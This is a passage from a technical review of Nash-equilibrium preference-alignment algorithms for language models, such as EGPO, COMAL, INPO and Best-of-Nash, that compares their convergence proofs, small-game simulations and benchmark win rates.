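| MPO | last | regularised | distance falls as $(1+\eta\beta)^{-T}$ | small enough $\eta$ |
| MPO | last | original | none, only eventual convergence | first reference policy gives every response some probability |
| ONPO | average | original | gap falls as $1/T$ | exact win rates |
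| ONPO | last | original | exponential, constant not stated | only one equilibrium |
| EGPO | last | regularised | distance falls as $(1-\eta\beta)^{T}$ | $\eta \le 1/(\beta + 2\lvert\mathcal{Y}\rvert + 1)$ |
| EGPO | last | original | gap $g$ after about $1/(\eta g)$ updates, times logarithmic factors | same limit on $\eta$, uniform reference policy |
| COMAL | last | original | none, only eventual convergence | some equilibrium uses every response that the initial policy can give |

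The entries for SPO, SPPO, Nash-MD and INPO follow a comparison by Zhou and colleagues. It lists no last-policy guarantee for ONPO, but the ONPO paper proves one for games with a single equilibrium. Eventual convergence is the weakest kind of guarantee here, because the gap can still be any size after any finite number of rounds.

### Text in the constants

EGPO's step size $\eta$ can be at most $1/(\beta + 2|\mathcal{Y}| + 1)$, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ responses of ten tokens, which limits $\eta$ to about $5 \times 10^{-48}$. At $\beta = 0.01$, the proof's bound on the distance to the regularised equilibrium then takes about $10^{49}$ updates to halve, far too many to run.

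For the original game, Zhou and colleagues summarise their result as $\tilde{O}(1/g)$ iterations, where the tilde should hide only logarithmic factors. The theorem requires about $1/(\eta g)$ updates times logarithmic factors, and the limit on $\eta$ makes $1/(\eta g)$ equal to $2|\mathcal{Y}|/g$. For ten-token responses and a gap of 0.1, the logarithmic factors alone multiply the number of updates by about 100,000. They also allow for noise in the win rates and stress that it adds only a constant term to the bound. In the bound on the regularised gap, that constant is about $10^{100}$ for ten-token responses, $\beta = 0.01$ and one win-or-lose verdict per estimate.

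These numbers depend more on the proof technique than on the game. Liu and colleagues prove that plain mirror descent converges exponentially in the same regularised game with a step size of up to $\beta/(\beta^2 + 0.5)$. This limit doesn't depend on the number of responses. At $\beta = 0.01$, about 7,000 updates halve the distance to the equilibrium, whether there are three responses or $10^{470}$.

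The next table compares the proofs by how many exact updates, starting from a uniform policy, guarantee a gap of 0.1 in the original game.

| Proof | Policy | Ten tokens | A hundred tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | average | 170,000 | 1.7 million |
| ONPO | average | 4,300 | 43,000 |
| Mirror descent in a regularised game with very small $\beta$ | last | 210 million | 26 billion |
| EGPO | last | $10^{53}$ | $10^{478}$ |

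(The ONPO row needs a note. The ONPO paper bounds the gap by $4\sqrt{D}/T$, where $D$ is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting one. Its step size never exceeds 1/2, though, and the usual proof contains a term $D/\eta$, which is then at least $2D$, so $\sqrt{D}$ looks too small for text. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, bound the gap of the same update rule on $N$ responses by $(4\log N + 1)/T$, and the table uses their version.)

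Except for EGPO's, these bounds grow only with the logarithm of the number of responses or the square of that logarithm. A training run could plausibly include tens of thousands of updates, so the number of possible texts doesn't explain the gap between these theorems and practice.

### What counts as an update

The main obstacle is the requirement that updates be exact. An exact update changes the probability of every possible response to every prompt, in line with its true win rate. In the language-model runs in the revised version of *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026), one iteration covers five sampled responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and a run has 18 iterations. The ONPO paper describes three iterations as typical. Even after three exact updates, the ONPO bound for hundred-token responses is about 1,400, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1.

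A neural network generalises from the responses it has seen, so training also changes the probability of responses it has not seen. This may or may not bring a practical update close to the exact one. The theorems don't cover this effect because they assume that every response has its own adjustable parameter. Zhou and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their work.

Each method requires something that is hard to compute or detect in practice. Nash-MD should sample from a blend of two policies, but nobody can compute the blend's exact probabilities, and the ONPO paper notes that the guarantees for the approximate blend are unclear. SPPO needs the win rate of each response against the current policy, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that estimating it to within 0.1 takes more than a hundred comparisons per response. MPO should change its reference policy when it reaches a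 regularised equilibrium, but Wang and colleagues concede that this point is hard to recognise, so they change the policy after a fixed number of iterations. A usable measure of the regularised gap would show when the equilibrium has been reached.

When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with INPO, the model deteriorated rapidly after the sixth iteration, and the run was stable only with a much stronger penalty on changes to the policy. They measured this by win rates against other trained models, which can fall while the distance to an equilibrium shrinks. The result therefore doesn't strictly contradict INPO's convergence theorem, but it would be surprising if the run were behaving as the proof describes.

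### Assumptions about the equilibrium

COMAL's theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial policy can generate. In the revised version, Liu and colleagues keep this assumption and call it mild compared with earlier work, which puts a fixed bound on how far any policy's log-probabilities may move during training.

COMAL's assumption is very strong for text. At an equilibrium $\pi^*$, no response has a win rate above 1/2 against $\pi^*$. The policy's win rate against itself is exactly 1/2, and this is the average of the win rates of the responses it uses, so each of those must be exactly 1/2. If $\pi^*$ uses every possible response, then every possible response ties with it. A language model sampled without restrictions gives some probability to every string of tokens, including gibberish such as a hundred commas. The assumption therefore requires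 the judge to find gibberish as good, on average, as the answers of $\pi^*$, so it fails for any judge who reliably rejects gibberish.

Only the claim about the last policy needs this. The proof contains an inequality that holds without the assumption, and summing it over $T$ rounds gives, for every response $y$,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y \succ \pi_{t+1}) - \frac{1}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{T}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}.$$

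With one round, this is the bound on how much an opponent who always gives $y$ can gain against a regularised equilibrium. With more rounds, the bound is divided by the number of rounds. For a response with a log-probability of −200 and $\beta = 0.01$, forty rounds lower it from 2 to 0.05. Replacing the reference policy therefore helps against long, individually improbable answers, provided one can solve each regularised game exactly and is willing to use the average policy.

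The 2026 version also proves that approximate solutions suffice for the last policy if the error in each round stays below a tolerance that depends on the number of responses and the smallest probability in the equilibrium. For ten-token responses, this tolerance is a decimal with about $10^{96}$ zeros after the point. Even in the three-answer game that Liu and colleagues use for their simulations, the tolerance in the first round is at most about $10^{-19}$, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to resolve.

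ONPO's last-policy theorem assumes a single equilibrium. If a judge treats two phrasings of an answer as interchangeable, and an equilibrium uses one of them, it can shift probability to the other and remain an equilibrium. Real preference models score almost any two texts slightly differently, which may restore uniqueness but makes convergence slow. Suppose the win rates of two paraphrases never differ by more than a millionth. At the largest permitted step size of 1/8, changing the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of $e$ takes at least eight million updates. (An opponent could hardly exploit the wrong ratio. KL distance from an equilibrium and exploitability are different things, and a policy can be far from the equilibrium by the first measure and nearly unbeatable by the second.)

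### Worst cases and design

A defender of these theorems can reply that such bounds describe worst cases. The theorems are meant to show which update rules go wrong even under ideal conditions, and a better rule may improve results long before the bound becomes informative. Liu and colleagues come close to this view. They take the idea of replacing the reference policy from their convergence proof, and they argue that their experiments and several others give extensive evidence that algorithms with last-policy guarantees are effective for language models.

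Much of this is right. Two proofs about the same regularised game require numbers of updates that differ by more than forty orders of magnitude, so at least one of the bounds is very loose. COMAL also converges in the three-answer simulation with ordinary floating-point numbers, even though their precision falls far short of what its theorem requires. A rule whose last policy cycles in a game with three answers is a poor candidate for a game with $10^{470}$ answers.

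But if the theorem only suggested a good design, it isn't evidence about a trained model. The case for the model then depends on measuring how well the design worked, and the measurements in these papers are mostly win rates against particular opponents.

### A game restricted to sampled responses

Hosseini and colleagues avoid the sum over all texts by playing the game on a sample. They do so while the model is answering and leave its weights alone, so their method also suits models that outsiders can only query. For each prompt, their Best-of-Nash algorithm works as follows:

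1. Draw $N$ responses from the reference policy.
2. Have a preference model compare every pair and enter the results in an $N \times N$ matrix. With $N = 64$, this takes 2,016 comparisons.
3. Solve a linear programme for the mixture of the $N$ responses whose worst win rate against any one of them is as high as possible.
4. Answer with a response drawn from that mixture.

The worst win rate in step 3 is always 1/2, so the mixture's gap is zero when measured within the sample using the preference model. A second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, is faster for large $N$. It replaces the linear programme with ONPO's update rule and uses the average policy.

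An opponent can still win with a response outside the sample, or with one that the preference model underrates. The theorem covers both. It measures the preference model $\hat P$ by its root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ over pairs of responses from the reference policy,

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\big(\hat P(y \succ y') - P(y \succ y')\big)^2\right],$$

and the reference policy by its universal coverage,

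$$C_{\text{uni}} = \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

A large $C_{\text{uni}}$ means poor coverage. If $N \ge 4\log(2/\varepsilon)\, C_{\text{uni}}$, the duality gap of Best-of-Nash is at most $3\varepsilon\, C_{\text{uni}}$. For Nash Mirror Descent, the factor is 5 instead of 3.

The product of error and coverage appears because $\varepsilon$ is an average that gives rare responses little weight. A pair $(y, y')$ has weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')$ in that average, once in each order. The error on this pair can therefore be as large as $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$ without raising the average above $\varepsilon$. When both responses are among the rarest, this is $\varepsilon\, C_{\text{uni}}/\sqrt{2}$, and an opponent can choose such a rare response.

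### Universal coverage of text

The maximum in $C_{\text{uni}}$ has a simple solution. No policy gives a response a probability above 1, so the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is never more than $1/\min_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, and neither is its average. A policy that always gives the reference policy's least likely response reaches this limit. Hence

$$C_{\text{uni}} = \frac{1}{\min_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

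Among the $10^{47}$ possible responses of ten tokens, the least likely has a probability of at most $10^{-47}$, so $C_{\text{uni}}$ is at least $10^{47}$. For a hundred tokens, $C_{\text{uni}}$ is at least $10^{470}$. The true values are much higher because language models' output distributions are far from uniform. Sampling rules that exclude unlikely tokens don't help, because the ratio is infinite for an opponent that uses an excluded response.

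A duality gap never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(3C_{\text{uni}})$. For ten-token responses, the preference model's average error would have to be below about $3 \times 10^{-48}$, and the algorithm would have to draw more than $10^{49}$ responses to each prompt.

The condition on $N$ requires a sample so large that even the rarest response appears in it $4\log(2/\varepsilon)$ times on average. Such a sample contains practically every possible response, so the restricted game is essentially the whole game, which makes the theorem less surprising. With the 64 responses that Hosseini and colleagues draw in their main experiments, the bound is informative only if the model has at most four possible responses.

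### The two-world proof

Could a cleverer algorithm do better? Hosseini and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, none can. They consider $K$ responses, all equally likely under the reference policy, so that $C_{\text{uni}} = K$. According to the preference model, $y_1$ beats every other response with probability $\tfrac12 + \delta$, and the others tie among themselves. The truth is one of two worlds, each of which differs from the preference model only in how $y_1$ compares with $y_2$:

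- In world A, $y_1$ beats $y_2$ with probability $\tfrac12 + 3\delta$, so $y_1$ is the best response to give.
- In world B, $y_1$ beats $y_2$ with probability only $\tfrac12 - \delta$, so $y_2$ is the best response to give.

The preference model is off by $2\delta$ in both worlds, which makes $\varepsilon = 2\sqrt{2}\,\delta/K$. An algorithm that sees only the preference model can't tell the worlds apart, so it gives $y_1$ the same probability $p$ in both. In world A, an opponent that always gives $y_1$ achieves a gap of at least $2(1-p)\delta$. In world B, an opponent that always gives $y_2$ achieves $2p\delta$. Whatever $p$ is, one of these is at least $\delta$, and

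$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon\, C_{\text{uni}}}{2\sqrt{2}}.$$

This matches the upper bound except for a factor of about 8.5. Since $\tfrac12 + 3\delta$ has to be a probability, $\delta$ can't exceed 1/6, so the theorem holds only for $\varepsilon \le \sqrt{2}/(3K)$. For ten-token responses, this limit on $\varepsilon$ is about $5 \times 10^{-48}$. The bounds therefore match only for preference models that are almost perfect, and the lower bound on the gap never exceeds 1/6.

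For less accurate preference models, a simpler construction gives a worse result. Suppose the preference model scores every comparison as a tie, but one unknown response actually beats all the others every time. Whatever policy the algorithm chooses, some response has a probability of at most $1/K$. If that response is the unbeatable one, the gap is at least $1 - 1/K$. The preference model is wrong only about comparisons with a single response, so its average error is below $1/\sqrt{2K}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-24}$ for ten-token responses. No test on sampled pairs would detect such an error. A low average error therefore can't guarantee a small gap against unrestricted opponents.

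Hosseini and colleagues contrast this with methods that use a reward model. For those methods, the best achievable error grows only with the square root of the coverage, and only the coverage of the one policy chosen for comparison matters, whereas the opponent in a preference game can be any policy.

Bounds against limited opponents demand less accuracy from the preference model. If an opponent never gives a response more than $M$ times its probability under the reference policy, the model's estimate of the win rate between that opponent and Best-of-Nash is off by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{MN}$. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because Best-of-Nash picks from $N$ samples and so never gives a response more than $N$ times its reference probability. With $M = 1000$ and $N = 64$, keeping the error in the win rate below 0.1 requires an average error of less than 0.0004. Preference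 models of human judgements are likely to be far less accurate than that, but the bound does cover opponents that someone could build.

### What the experiments measured

None of the experiments in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* estimates the duality gap. Hosseini and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of three datasets, drew 64 responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compare the chosen response with the dataset's reference answer. The win rates, counting a draw as half a win, were:

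| Dataset | Base model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Highest average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

On TLDR the win rate rose steadily with the number of samples. Because it was measured against one fixed set of answers, it can't confirm that Best-of-Nash gets closer to the equilibrium, although the paper presents it as confirmation. The paper's comparison with trained models has the same limitation. On HelpSteer2, a small Qwen model fine-tuned with Nash-MD reached a win rate of 41.5%. Best-of-Nash applied to the model without fine-tuning reached 50.5%, but it had to generate 64 responses for every answer.

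The last column of the table gives results for a rule that picks the response with the highest average win rate within the sample, without computing an equilibrium. In 73.8% of the samples that Hosseini and colleagues checked, this response also beat each of the other 63 according to the preference model. The equilibrium of the restricted game is then that single response, so the methods agree. Hosseini and colleagues regard the agreement as a feature of the data and note that the simpler rule has no guarantee in the remaining samples. But with 100 prompts, the standard error of a win rate can be as high as five percentage points, so these experiments can't show whether solving for the equilibrium made any difference.

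## Simulations in games small enough to solve

When a prompt has only ten or a hundred possible answers, the preference function fits in a table. Multiplying the table by a policy's probabilities gives every answer's win rate against that policy, and the highest of these gives the exploitability exactly. Several papers test their algorithms on such games before applying them to language models. Because a best response is easy to find in these games, the tests show whether an update rule moves toward the equilibrium.

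### One update by hand

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A, B and C then have win rates of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.52 against a policy that gives A 40% and B and C 30% each. Mirror descent multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta w}$, where $w$ is the win rate and $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to one. With $\eta = 5$, this multiplies B's probability by 0.905 and C's by 1.105, relative to A's. The new policy is 39.9% A, 27.1% B and 33.1% C.

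C gains because A is common. But a larger share of C makes B stronger, and a larger share of B then makes A stronger, so the policy keeps turning:

| Updates | Share of A, B, C | Exploitability of the latest policy | Exploitability of the average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 33%, 25%, 42% | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| 6 | 20%, 40%, 40% | 0.041 | 0.015 |
| 9 | 29%, 54%, 17% | 0.073 | 0.011 |
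| 12 | 65%, 21%, 14% | 0.088 | 0.012 |

After twelve updates A is again the most common answer, but the policy is further from the uniform mixture than when it started. This happens at any step size. Each update raises the KL distance from the equilibrium to the policy by

$$\log \sum_y \pi(y)\, e^{\eta\,(w_\pi(y) - 1/2)},$$

which is positive unless all three answers tie. (The policy's average win rate against itself is 1/2, and an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average.)

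The average policy behaves differently because an answer's probability keeps a record of its past win rates. An answer that went on beating the average policy would go on gaining probability, and no probability can exceed one. In this cycle, that argument limits the average policy's exploitability after $T$ updates to

$$\frac{1}{\eta T}\log\frac{1}{\min_y \pi_1(y)} + 0.02\,\eta.$$

At $\eta = 0.1$, the limit falls to 0.004 after 6,000 updates. At $\eta = 5$, the second term alone is 0.1, so the average in the table is not guaranteed to fall to zero.

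Besides the gaps of the last and the average policy, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) distinguishes the mean gap of a run's policies and the smallest gap among them. In the hand calculation, the last of the thirteen policies has an exploitability of 0.088, the mean over all thirteen is 0.044, the smallest is 0.018, and the average policy has 0.012. A developer who releases one of the thirteen at random gets 0.044 on average, while drawing a new one at random for every response gives 0.012. Picking the best is easy in a simulation, but for a language model it would require measuring the gap first.

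### Spiralling out and spiralling in

Liu and colleagues ran a similar game with answers a, b and c, where b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. The only equilibrium gives a, b and c probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Every algorithm started from 20% a, 50% b and 30% c, which has an exploitability of 0.14. With exact updates, mirror descent moved away from the equilibrium and COMAL converged to it.

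A second experiment gave the algorithms comparisons instead of exact win rates, with enough samples to make the noise small. In this setting, iterative IPO, which minimises the IPO loss on fresh samples in each round, is the same as mirror descent up to sampling error. Both iterative IPO and SPPO cycled. Iterative DPO kept switching between policies that almost always gave a single answer. In this game, a policy that always answers a, or always answers b, has a duality gap of 0.8, and one that always answers c has a gap of 0.6. An untrained policy that chooses uniformly at random has a gap of 0.07, so it is much harder to beat. INPO converged, but to the equilibrium of the regularised game.

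What separates the methods is the opponent they use to compute win rates. For COMAL it is the new policy itself, which therefore has to be solved for. Close to the equilibrium of the 70% cycle, one exact update multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by a fixed factor:

| Update | Opponent for the win rates | Factor | At $\eta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | current policy | $\sqrt{1 + \eta^2/75}$ | 1.15 |
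| EGPO's two steps, without a penalty | policy after a trial step | $\sqrt{1 - \eta^2/75 + (\eta^2/75)^2}$ | 0.88 |
| COMAL, with $\beta = 1/\eta$ | the new policy | $1/\sqrt{1 + \eta^2/75}$ | 0.87 |

The factor for mirror descent is above one at every step size, but small steps make the spiral very tight. At $\eta = 0.1$, the policy takes about 540 updates to complete one loop and ends up less than 4% further out.

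### Ten random answers

Zhou and colleagues worked in the regularised game. For each of several random games, they drew the win rates between ten answers uniformly from 0 to 1 and chose a random reference policy. Their tabular policies have one adjustable parameter per answer. Their neural policies use a small three-layer network, which they tested on games with 100 answers. Exact updates use the true win rates, and noisy updates use 100 samples each.

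| Policy and updates | Answers | $\beta$ (step size) |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular, exact | 10 | 0.001 (0.0002), 0.01 (0.02), 0.1 (0.1) |
| Tabular, noisy | 10 | 0.01 (0.0002) |
| Neural, exact | 100 | 0.01 (0.003) |
| Neural, noisy | 100 | 0.1 (0.001) |

In the exact tabular runs, EGPO's gap followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so it fell exponentially, as the theorem predicts. This held at $\beta = 0.1$ even with a step size about twice the theorem's limit. EGPO's lead over the other methods was largest at $\beta = 0.01$.

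At larger $\beta$, mirror descent did about as well as EGPO. A calculation of their behavior near the equilibrium suggests the difference is modest even at $\beta = 0.01$. In rock-paper-scissors where the winning move always wins, with a uniform reference policy and a step size of 0.02, EGPO approaches the equilibrium about 18% faster per update at this $\beta$. But each EGPO update needs two gradient computations, so mirror descent makes more progress with the same computation. The gap between EGPO and the remaining methods has other causes.

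Nash-MD's gap levelled off above zero. In these runs, it trains against a blend that gives the reference policy a weight of 0.125, whereas in the theory that weight is $\eta\beta$, or 0.0002 at $\beta = 0.01$. Setting the update to zero shows that training stops when the blend is the equilibrium of a game with penalty $\beta/0.875$ and the policy is the best response to the blend at penalty $\beta$. That policy isn't the equilibrium at $\beta$, so more updates can't close the gap. The remaining gap can be tiny, however. In the 70% cycle with an 80–10–10 reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 0.0004, which is easy to see on a logarithmic plot but would hardly matter in practice.

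Zhou and colleagues ran two versions of online IPO. Version 1 draws pairs of answers uniformly from all answers and is equivalent to mirror descent. Version 2 draws them from the current policy, and its duality gap didn't fall exponentially even with exact updates. In its gradient, the log-probability of an answer $y$ moves at $|\mathcal{Y}|\,\pi(y)$ times the speed it would have under uniform sampling, which explains the result. With ten answers, for example, the log-probability of an answer that has a probability of 0.1% moves at a hundredth of the speed. This slowdown for unlikely answers matters for language models because they normally train on their own samples.

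Learning from noisy updates takes many samples even in a game this small. At the theorem's rate, the noisy tabular run, with its step size, would need about 350,000 updates, or 35 million samples, to halve its distance to the equilibrium. Ten answers form only 45 pairs, so about 110,000 comparisons would be enough to estimate every win rate to within a standard error of one percentage point. The setting most like language-model training, a network with noisy updates, is tested only at the easier $\beta$ of 0.1.

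### A network that reads the prompt

The networks of Zhou and colleagues received random numbers as input because the game had no prompts. Tiapkin and colleagues added them. Each prompt is a random 2 × 2 matrix $\Theta_x$, and for 100 answers the preferences are

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(A_{y,y'} - A_{y',y}\big), \qquad A = U\,\Theta_x V^{\top},$$

where $U$ and $V$ are fixed random matrices with two columns. A three-layer network with 128 units per hidden layer reads the four numbers of $\Theta_x$ and outputs the policy. The reference policy is uniform and $\beta = 0.01$. Since every prompt has its own game, the network has to generalise to games it hasn't seen. The exploitability on any one prompt is exact, while the average over prompts has to come from a sample.

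The paper's own method, Nash Prox, adds a second, stronger penalty that keeps the policy near a slowly moving average of its past weights. Averaged over 25 random seeds, Nash Prox reached a lower regularised exploitability than online IPO, online DPO, EGPO and Nash-MD. Online DPO diverged. Every baseline's exploitability rose and fell during training, and EGPO's trial step didn't stabilise the network.

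Tiapkin and colleagues take the rises and falls in exploitability as direct evidence that their stability condition, a lower limit on $\beta$, is necessary. In their theory section they are more careful, and leave open whether the condition is only a by-product of the proof. The experiment can't settle this, partly because exploitability over a few updates is a poor guide to whether a policy is approaching the equilibrium. In the hand calculation, it fell from 0.020 to 0.018 over the first three updates while the KL distance from the equilibrium more than doubled. Exploitability can also rise while the policy gets closer to the equilibrium, so a rising curve doesn't prove that a method won't converge. Adam, the optimiser in these runs, and the random batches of 128 prompts could also make the curves uneven. But Tiapkin and colleagues tried five learning rates for each baseline, so one badly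 chosen rate doesn't explain the instability.

The same paper includes a game of rock-paper-scissors with deterministic wins, $\beta = 0.01$ and a reference policy of (11/18, 1/3, 1/18). EGPO did help in this game. Both EGPO and Nash Prox followed steadier paths than online IPO. EGPO did better early on, and Nash Prox did better later. Even the exact solution of this regularised game has an exploitability of about 0.014 in the unregularised game.

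### Where the simulations disagree

Zhou et al. and Tiapkin et al. plot the gaps as curves without listing final values, so readers can compare the papers only by the shapes of the curves.

| Simulation | Answers | Preferences | $\beta$ | Runs | Course of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 3 | fixed cycle | 0, except for INPO | one starting point | COMAL: to zero; iterative DPO: between about 0.6 and 0.8 at its extremes |
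| Zhou and colleagues, tabular | 10 | uniform random | 0.001 to 0.1 | several games | EGPO: exponential fall; Nash-MD: stops above zero |
| Zhou and colleagues, neural | 100 | uniform random | 0.01 and 0.1 | several games | curves only |
| Tiapkin and colleagues, rock-paper-scissors | 3 | certain wins | 0.01 | single paths | uneven for all methods |
| Tiapkin and colleagues, with prompts | 100 | low-rank, vary by prompt | 0.01 | 25 seeds | lowest for Nash Prox; uneven for the baselines |

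Liu and colleagues find that mirror descent cycles, while Zhou and colleagues find that it converges. Both are right because convergence depends on a KL penalty, which pulls the policy inwards. In the 70% cycle with a uniform reference policy, this pull overcomes the outward spiral if $\eta < 2\beta/(\beta^2 + 1/75)$. The limit on the step size is about 8.6 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 1.5 at $\beta = 0.01$. Without the penalty, mirror descent does not converge at any step size.

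The results on replacing the reference policy are harder to reconcile. COMAL and MPO both do this, and COMAL converges in the three-answer game. Chen and colleagues found that MPO, SPPO and ONPO all failed on small games, even after an extensive search for good settings. For methods with guarantees only for the average policy, they evaluated that policy, so cycling of the last policy can't explain SPPO's failure. They blame nested optimisation: each round contains its own minimisation problem, which a few gradient steps solve slowly and unstably. Liu and colleagues instead used exact gradients or many samples. Together, the two results suggest that replacing the reference policy works when each round's game is solved well, but that this is difficult even with a short list of answers.

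EGPO is among the fastest methods in its own paper but fails to stabilise the network in the next paper. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the failure to using a network. A more specific explanation is that a trial step computed on 128 prompts also changes the policy on every other prompt, so it predicts the next opponent less well on those prompts. This can't happen in rock-paper-scissors or the games of Zhou and colleagues, which have no other prompts. Tuning may also matter, since the proposed method comes out ahead in all three papers.

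### From a table to text

If a method cycles in a game with three answers and exact win rates, better sampling won't fix it. The last policy of SPPO or iterative IPO therefore doesn't always approach a von Neumann winner. How often this matters depends on how common preference cycles are. In a random ten-answer game like those of Zhou and colleagues, the chance that some answer beats all the others is $10/2^9$, or 2%, and with 100 answers it is practically zero. But most of the samples of real text that Hosseini and colleagues checked contained such an answer. When there is one, mirror descent with small steps converges to it, so the simulations probably exaggerate the harm from cycling.

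Success in a small game is weaker evidence about language models, because a language model learns only from the answers it samples. In a deliberately hard game from *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, INPO's gap at $\beta = 0.01$ stays above a fixed constant with at least 90% probability until it has drawn about 1.8 billion samples. The same update rule converges exponentially when the updates are exact and the steps are small enough.

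Step sizes don't carry over to language models either. Liu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 500 for iterative IPO in their language-model runs. In the 70% cycle, one exact update with that $\eta$ would turn the 40–30–30 policy into one that picks C with a probability of 99.99%. Fine-tuning a network on one pair of sampled responses per prompt changes it by a different amount, which can't be predicted from a game with three answers.

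## Win rates against a fixed baseline

When the answers are texts, nobody can look up a best response in a table, so papers on Nash-style training report benchmark scores instead, most often from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Each benchmark has a fixed list of prompts and one stored answer per prompt from a baseline model. The model under test answers the same prompts, and a language model judge compares each answer with the stored one. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins.

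AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with stored answers from GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. Arena-Hard v0.1 has 500 technical problems with stored answers from GPT-4-0314, an older version of GPT-4. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), its judge follows a longer procedure in which it writes its own solution, rates the two answers on a five-point scale, and then repeats the rating with the answers in the opposite order.

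### What a score proves

Exploitability takes the maximum over all opponents, and a baseline opponent $b$ is one of them. Hence

$$E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \tfrac12 \;\ge\; P(b \succ \pi) - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12 - P(\pi \succ b).$$

The duality gap is at least twice the right-hand side. A model that wins 40% of its comparisons with the baseline therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.1 and a gap of at least 0.2.

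When the win rate is above 50%, the bound is negative and gives no information, since exploitability is never negative. Suppose a policy always gives answer $y$ and beats the baseline 70% of the time, and there is one other possible answer, $z$. The policy's exploitability is zero if $y$ always beats $z$ and 0.5, the highest possible value, if $z$ always beats $y$, but its win rate against the baseline is 70% in both cases.

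A win rate above 50% proves that the baseline is exploitable. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) quotes a win rate of 59.8% for a version of Nash-MD against a model trained with RLHF to summarise texts. The RLHF model's exploitability is therefore at least 0.098, but this win rate doesn't bound the exploitability of the Nash-MD model.

The inequality requires a plain win rate. AlpacaEval 2 scores are usually length-controlled, meaning that a statistical model adjusts the win rate for differences in length because judges tend to favour long answers. A length-controlled score of 42% doesn't mean that the model lost 58% of its comparisons, so it gives no strict bound.

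For the regularised game, the bound becomes

$$E_\beta(\pi) \;\ge\; P(b \succ \pi) - \tfrac12 - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Stored answers act as an opponent that always gives the same response to a given prompt. As calculated earlier, the penalty on such an opponent is 2 when its answers have log-probabilities of −200 and $\beta = 0.01$. Even if this baseline won every comparison, the result would prove nothing about the regularised gap unless the tested policy's own divergence exceeded 150.

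### Reporting practice

Two later papers adopt the regularised duality gap that Zhang and colleagues use for INPO. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO), Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a policy against several of its past versions at once. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) adapt INPO to image-generating diffusion models. None of the three papers estimates the gap in its main text. Where the table gives two scores, the first is the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score and the second is from Arena-Hard.

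| Method | Duality gap | Baseline opponent | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO, Zhang and colleagues | defined and bounded, not measured | GPT-4 Turbo; GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | 42.6%; 37.8% |
| SPPO, rerun by Zhang and colleagues | not measured | GPT-4 Turbo; GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | 32.8%; 29.2% |
| MNPO, main version, Wu and colleagues | defined, not measured | not named in the main text | GPT-5-mini | 57.3%; 52.3% |
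| INPO, rerun by Wu and colleagues | not measured | not named in the main text | GPT-5-mini | 56.1%; 48.0% |
| SPPO, rerun by Wu and colleagues | not measured | not named in the main text | GPT-5-mini | 56.0%; 43.9% |
| Diff.-NPO (images), Hu and colleagues | defined, not measured | the image model before this training | five automatic scorers | averages of 72.6% to 78.9% |

INPO's 37.8% win rate on Arena-Hard implies an exploitability of at least 0.12 under that benchmark's prompts and judge. SPPO's 43.9% in the later rerun implies at least 0.06. MNPO's 52.3% is above 50%, so it gives no lower bound above zero, but it doesn't show that MNPO is less exploitable than the other two.

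Other models' scores in the same table suggest that the MNPO model is easy to beat. GPT-5 scored 98.1% on Arena-Hard under the same judge. If a Bradley–Terry model held between whole models, GPT-5 would beat the MNPO model about 98% of the time, for an exploitability of 0.48. A score of 52% is therefore poor evidence that the MNPO model is near a von Neumann winner among all policies. This isn't a criticism of the training method, since a model with 9 billion parameters isn't expected to match GPT-5.

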